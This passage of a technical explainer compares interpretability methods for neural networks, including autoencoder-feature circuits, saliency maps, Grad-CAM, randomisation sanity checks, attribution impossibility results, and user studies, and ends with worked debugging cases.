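It is less clear that the features are better units. In a second part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for where a model stores a specific variable, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. They swapped the selected units between two prompts and checked whether the output changed as expected. For the answers to easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, this worked in 82% of cases with ordinary dimensions of the activations and 70% with autoencoder features, averaged over layers. Overall, they concluded that the features were no better than ordinary dimensions.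 Li and Subramani found no circuit of neurons or larger components that was both consistent within a task and specific to it, and they report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features don't solve this problem.

Researchers can combine the approaches by finding a circuit in the original model and using autoencoders only to label it. Wu and Barez did this for "The doctor said that", using a circuit with 100 edges and an NDF above 0.9. Early nodes mostly contained features for doctors and medicine. The attention heads in layer 4 had medical, male and female features, and sent signals to many later nodes. The MLP blocks in layers 5 and 11 had male features but no female ones.

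This is a plausible account of how the model arrives at "he", but it has a gap. The MLP block in layer 9 contains features related to women, but neither of the two nodes that feed it in the circuit does. Either the circuit leaves out a connection or the autoencoders missed something. The autoencoders were also trained on whole attention layers, so it is uncertain which head a feature belongs to.

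Each of these circuits explains only one output token. That is enough when the answer is a pronoun or a multiple-choice letter, but for a longer answer the model runs once per token. According to Wu and Barez, no existing method fully handles the connections between those runs.

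## Choosing between a targeted internal explanation and a saliency map

A saliency map is often enough to show where the evidence lies in a single input. A targeted internal explanation takes more work, but it is worthwhile when someone needs to know which internal features matter or whether a finding holds for many inputs. The table compares the two as people typically use them.

| | Saliency map | Targeted internal explanation |
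|---|---|---|
| Usual question | Which parts of this input affect the class score? | Which internal units affect the chosen quantity? |
| Inputs covered | one | one, a class or a whole dataset |
| Internal features | not shown | ranked, but without names |
| Computation | one forward and one backward pass for a plain gradient, 20 to 300 calls for integrated gradients | one forward and one partial backward pass per input, plus more to picture the top units |
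| Access needed | the weights, or only the output scores for an occlusion map | the weights and hidden activations |
| Work for a person | look at the picture | name the important units and check the names |

The choice rarely depends on computing time. Suppose a researcher ranks the feature maps in a layer over 100 photographs, then visualizes the top five on ten of those photographs. The ranking takes 100 backward passes and the visualizations take 50. Plain gradient maps of the same ten photographs would take only 10, but integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 500. The internal explanation takes longer to interpret than to compute, because a person has to work out what the five feature maps detect.

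Someone who can only send images to a network and read its scores has to use a saliency map. They can't measure anything about hidden units, but they can make an occlusion map by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how far the score falls.

### The comparison in the 2018 paper

Leino and colleagues compared their method with six others on five properties. The first three are whether a user can choose the quantity of interest, the distribution of interest and the internal units to score. The fourth, marginality, means that an input's score depends only on its own partial derivative. The fifth, sensitivity, means that a feature gets some credit if changing it alone changes the prediction. The table gives their comparison in words.

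| Method | Quantity | Distribution | Internal units | Marginality | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-directed explanations | yes | yes | yes | yes | with some settings |
| Integrated gradients | – | limited | – | yes | yes |
| Simple Taylor decomposition | – | limited | – | yes | – |
| Sensitivity analysis (the plain gradient) | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Deconvolution | – | – | only as a step | – | – |
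| Guided backpropagation | – | – | only as a step | yes | – |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | – | limited | only as a step | with some settings | with some settings |

Simple Taylor decomposition uses a linear approximation of the network around a reference image. Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to visualize feature maps. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass.

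The choice of columns favours the first row. Three of the five columns are settings of the method that Leino and colleagues were proposing, so that method was guaranteed a tick in each. There is no column for the work of interpreting units, or for completeness, which integrated gradients always satisfies and internal influence generally doesn't.

The empty cells under "Quantity" are also misleading. A user can apply the plain gradient or integrated gradients to the difference between two class scores, because any number calculated from the output can be differentiated. People mostly explained one class at a time, but the methods don't require it. Averaging pixel gradients over a class is just as easy, although the result usually means less than an average over internal units.

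The table also leaves out the closest competing methods, Grad-CAM and conductance, which Leino and colleagues discuss in the text that follows it. Both use internal units, so both would have had a tick in the column that most clearly separates the first row from the rest.

One entry seems wrong to credit guided backpropagation with marginality. A network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and one that computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with two hidden units compute the same function, whose derivative is 1 for any positive $x$. Guided backpropagation gives $x$ a score of 1 in the first network but 2 in the second, because it discards the negative gradient. It therefore doesn't satisfy marginality.

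### Comparative maps and Grad-CAM

To make a saliency map for "why a sports car rather than a convertible?", we subtract the "convertible" logit from the "sports car" logit and differentiate the result with respect to the pixels. We have to subtract before taking absolute values. If a pixel's derivative is 2 for "sports car" and −2 for "convertible", both ordinary maps show 2 at that pixel, so subtracting one map from the other would give 0, while the comparative map shows 4.

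Grad-CAM comes even closer to a targeted internal explanation. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ is the logit of class $c$, each feature map gets the weight

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

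where $Z$ is the number of positions. The heat map is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the internal influence of a feature map, computed for one photograph and averaged over positions. So Grad-CAM uses a quantity of interest, a distribution and a slice. It then adds all the feature maps into one picture. Leino and colleagues say this step distinguishes Grad-CAM from their method, which keeps the units separate.

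The quantity being explained can be something other than a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a network that answers questions about images, and asked it what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

We can compare two classes in the same way. Suppose one feature map detects wheels and another detects roofs, and each has an activation of 1 over its part of the car and 0 elsewhere.

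| Feature map | Weight for "sports car" | Weight for "convertible" | Weight for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Roofs | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The ordinary Grad-CAM picture for "sports car" gives the wheels a value of 2 and the roof a value of 1, while the comparative picture gives the wheels 0 and the roof 2. Selvaraju and colleagues use a final ReLU to remove negative regions because these probably belong to other classes. In a comparison, however, the negative regions are the evidence for "convertible", so it is better to keep them and show them in another colour.

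Someone who has run Grad-CAM can also rank the feature maps by printing their individual weights and averaging them over a class. Grad-CAM's picture, however, can't separate two feature maps that respond to the same place. For example, if one detects the shape of the roof and another detects dark glass, both highlight the same part of the car.

The Grad-CAM map is also coarse. In VGG16 it has 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels of the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the result of guided backpropagation, but using guided backpropagation turned out to be questionable.

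### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses two tests to check whether popular saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't be showing what the original network learned about the classes.

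"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether saliency maps change when a network's weights are randomized and when the network is trained on random labels. It used the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

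Integrated gradients had a mixed result. Its signed scores stopped correlating with the original ones as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute scores remained highly correlated and the outline of the object stayed visible. This happens because integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores 0 whatever the network computes, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape. Integrated gradients therefore passes only for signed scores, although Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course notes on attribution, lists it as passing without that qualification.

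Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a map can correctly highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. So they built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed on the other tasks they designed.

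This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the network, although the evidence is mostly example pictures. The tests are also less useful for choosing between methods, because a method can pass on one task and fail on another.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further problems. The first is that a method can pass the tests by producing noise. A method scores better when its maps before and after randomisation are less similar, and two maps of pure noise have almost no similarity. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, so part of their success on these tests may come from noise instead of dependence on the weights.

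The second problem is that a correct map may rightly stay similar. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the network can't respond to it, whatever the upper layers compute. A correct map should therefore leave the lake blank, and randomising the upper layers shouldn't change that. In ResNet-34, a classifier with skip connections, randomising one layer left many class scores close to their original values.

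Binder and colleagues also measured how well each map agreed with the effect of blurring parts of the image. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Several of these researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, but the test is reasonable. But their second argument doesn't fully defend guided backpropagation, because the last step of the original test left no trained layers.

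A failed test is therefore a reason to look more closely at a method, and a pass is weak evidence in its favour. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which applies both tests to object detectors, likewise describes the tests as very basic requirements.

For internal explanations, randomising different layers can test the ranking and the pictures separately. Randomising only the layers above the slice should change which units rank highest, but not the pictures of what each unit responds to, because the layers below are unchanged. Randomising the layers below should change the pictures. Leino and colleagues ran neither test.

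Grad-CAM's result is encouraging for internal influence because the method's weights are derivatives with respect to hidden units. Gradient × activation could have the same weakness as integrated gradients, because a very active unit can have a high absolute score even when its derivative is random. If a researcher visualizes the units with guided backpropagation, the sharp edges in the image may have little to do with what a unit has learned.

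### What an attribution can't reveal

A saliency map can pass every randomisation test and still not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a result about complete and linear attributions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value, both meet these two conditions.

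Two functions of one input show the problem:

$$f_1(x)=\frac{x}{2},\qquad f_2(x)=\begin{cases}2x & x\le 1\\ 3-x & x>1\end{cases}$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$, so integrated gradients gives $x$ an attribution of 1 in both. But raising $x$ slightly above 2 raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$. The attribution doesn't reveal this difference, but the gradient at $x=2$ does, since it is ½ for $f_1$ and −1 for $f_2$.

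The theorem says that this can happen for any two kinds of behaviour near an example. Suppose a person uses the attribution to decide whether a network behaves in the first way or the second. Let $p$ be their chance of being right about networks of the first kind, in the worst case, and $q$ the same for the second kind. Then

$$p+q\le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves this limit without looking at the attribution, because it is right half the time in both cases.

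The first main assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the person is asking about, as a black image does when the question is about small changes to a bright pixel. The second is that the set of possible networks is varied enough to include functions like $f_2$, which behave one way near the example and another way further from it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods identify a linear model's behaviour correctly.

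A worst-case theorem doesn't show that attributions mislead on the networks people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then found the right answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network.

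SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one example, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. None of the methods was much better than guessing on images. But each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, while people read a saliency map by looking at whole regions, so the image results are weaker evidence against using a map to find a watermark that covers hundreds of pixels.

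They advise defining the task first and then testing the network on it directly. They calculate that, when testing whether any of ten pixels affects the output, about 20,000 runs can detect over 90% of real effects with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. Testing a particular watermark that someone already suspects takes far fewer runs, because the tester can paint over it and see what changes.

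The theorem is about input features, but a slice makes the hidden units the inputs to the upper part of the network. Suppose a unit's activation rises from 0 to 2 between the baseline and the photograph, and the upper part computes either $f_1$ or $f_2$. The unit's conductance is 1 in both cases, so a positive conductance doesn't show that raising the unit's activation further would raise the output.

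This particular result doesn't apply to internal influence measured on real inputs, because that measure isn't complete. But the measure describes only the effects of slight changes, so the advice to test the network directly applies here too.

### Whether people can use the explanations

In one test of their maps, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers explanations of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each explanation was for. The test used 90 image-category pairs, with nine answers for each kind of explanation.

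| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.4% |
| Deconvolution | 53.3% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.2% |

Random guessing between two objects would score 50%, so even the best result leaves a lot of room for error. Guided backpropagation's low score is consistent with its failure in the randomisation tests, since a map that mostly shows edges will look similar for both objects.

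In the other experiment, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on photographs that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG16). The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so workers could pick out the better network from its explanations. But the task didn't require them to say what was wrong with AlexNet or predict when either network would fail.

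In a case closer to real use from the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on validation images but was only 82% accurate on others. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the same number of images per class, and the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

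Here a saliency map led to a useful discovery without anyone having to name a hidden unit, and the better accuracy after retraining supports the discovery. But a map that highlights a face doesn't show whether the network uses gender, age or a surgical cap, so the researchers needed the count of men and women to find out.

Experiments with planted flaws have been less favorable to saliency maps. People who saw saliency maps did little better than guessing in the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, and explanations built from internal features beat Grad-CAM in the black-border experiment by Achtibat and colleagues.

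The black-border experiment is the best evidence here that internal explanations help people, but someone else chose the relevant features for the participants. Leino and colleagues did no experiment with users, so it is unclear whether people find more flaws when they also have to choose the quantity and name the units.

Researchers can test explanations without recruiting people by removing the parts of the data that the explanations mark as important. Bau Lab describes a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", which deletes the highest-scoring features from the training images and trains a new network. If the features mattered, accuracy should fall further than it does after deleting random ones. Many popular methods did no better than random selection. However, a retrained network can learn to use whatever remains, so ROAR measures both how much useful information the deleted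 features contained and how much the original network relied on them.

### When a saliency map is enough

A saliency map suits questions about location, such as whether a network relies on the animal or the snow behind it. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well these maps locate objects by drawing a box around the strongest region of each map for VGG16. The box or the label was wrong for 56.5% of images with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with plain gradients. Neither method is precise, but the network was trained on labels without any boxes. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and one partial backward pass.

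A map is also a good way to look for problems nobody has thought of. An unexpected bright patch in the corner of the maps for several photographs can suggest that the network relies on a shortcut, before anyone knows which class, layer or concept to ask about. Looking through a hundred maps may take less time than working out what a handful of units detect.

The main risk of a saliency map is that viewers easily accept a plausible picture. If the map highlights a car, a viewer may conclude that the network has learned what a sports car is, but the same map would fit a network that recognises only wheels. A simple way to test that conclusion is to edit the highlighted region and run the network again.

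### Three cases

Grad-CAM on a few dozen photographs of the class is a good first step for investigating a suspected watermark shortcut. If the watermark's position is already known, the map is unnecessary. The investigator can paint out the watermark, measure the change in the class's logit, and compare it with the effect of painting over an equally large patch elsewhere. The next step is to paste the watermark onto photographs that lack it. Internal units become useful if the network does rely on the watermark and someone wants to know which other classes use it, or wants to disable the watermark detector without harming those classes.

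When a network confuses two classes, a targeted internal explanation is usually worth the effort. It should measure influence on the difference between the two logits, separately for the photographs the network gets right and the ones it gets wrong. A comparative Grad-CAM picture is a quick first look. If it highlights something obvious, such as the roof, editing the roof may be enough to confirm the answer. If the same region matters for both classes, the next step is to rank the feature maps to find out what the network detects there, then remove the top few and check whether the confusion changes on new photographs.

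To explain one wrong answer from a language model, a researcher can find the first wrong token, choose a plausible correct one, and score the prompt's tokens by their effect on the difference between the two logits. Bau Lab gives the example of a model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If "cabinets" has a high score, changing it to "cabinet" shows whether the model then gives "is" a higher logit than "are". If no token stands out, or changing the high-scoring ones makes no difference, the fault may lie in a later step of the computation. Attribution patching can then be used to find the heads and neurons that raise the wrong token's logit relative to the correct one's, and replacing their activations tests whether they matter.
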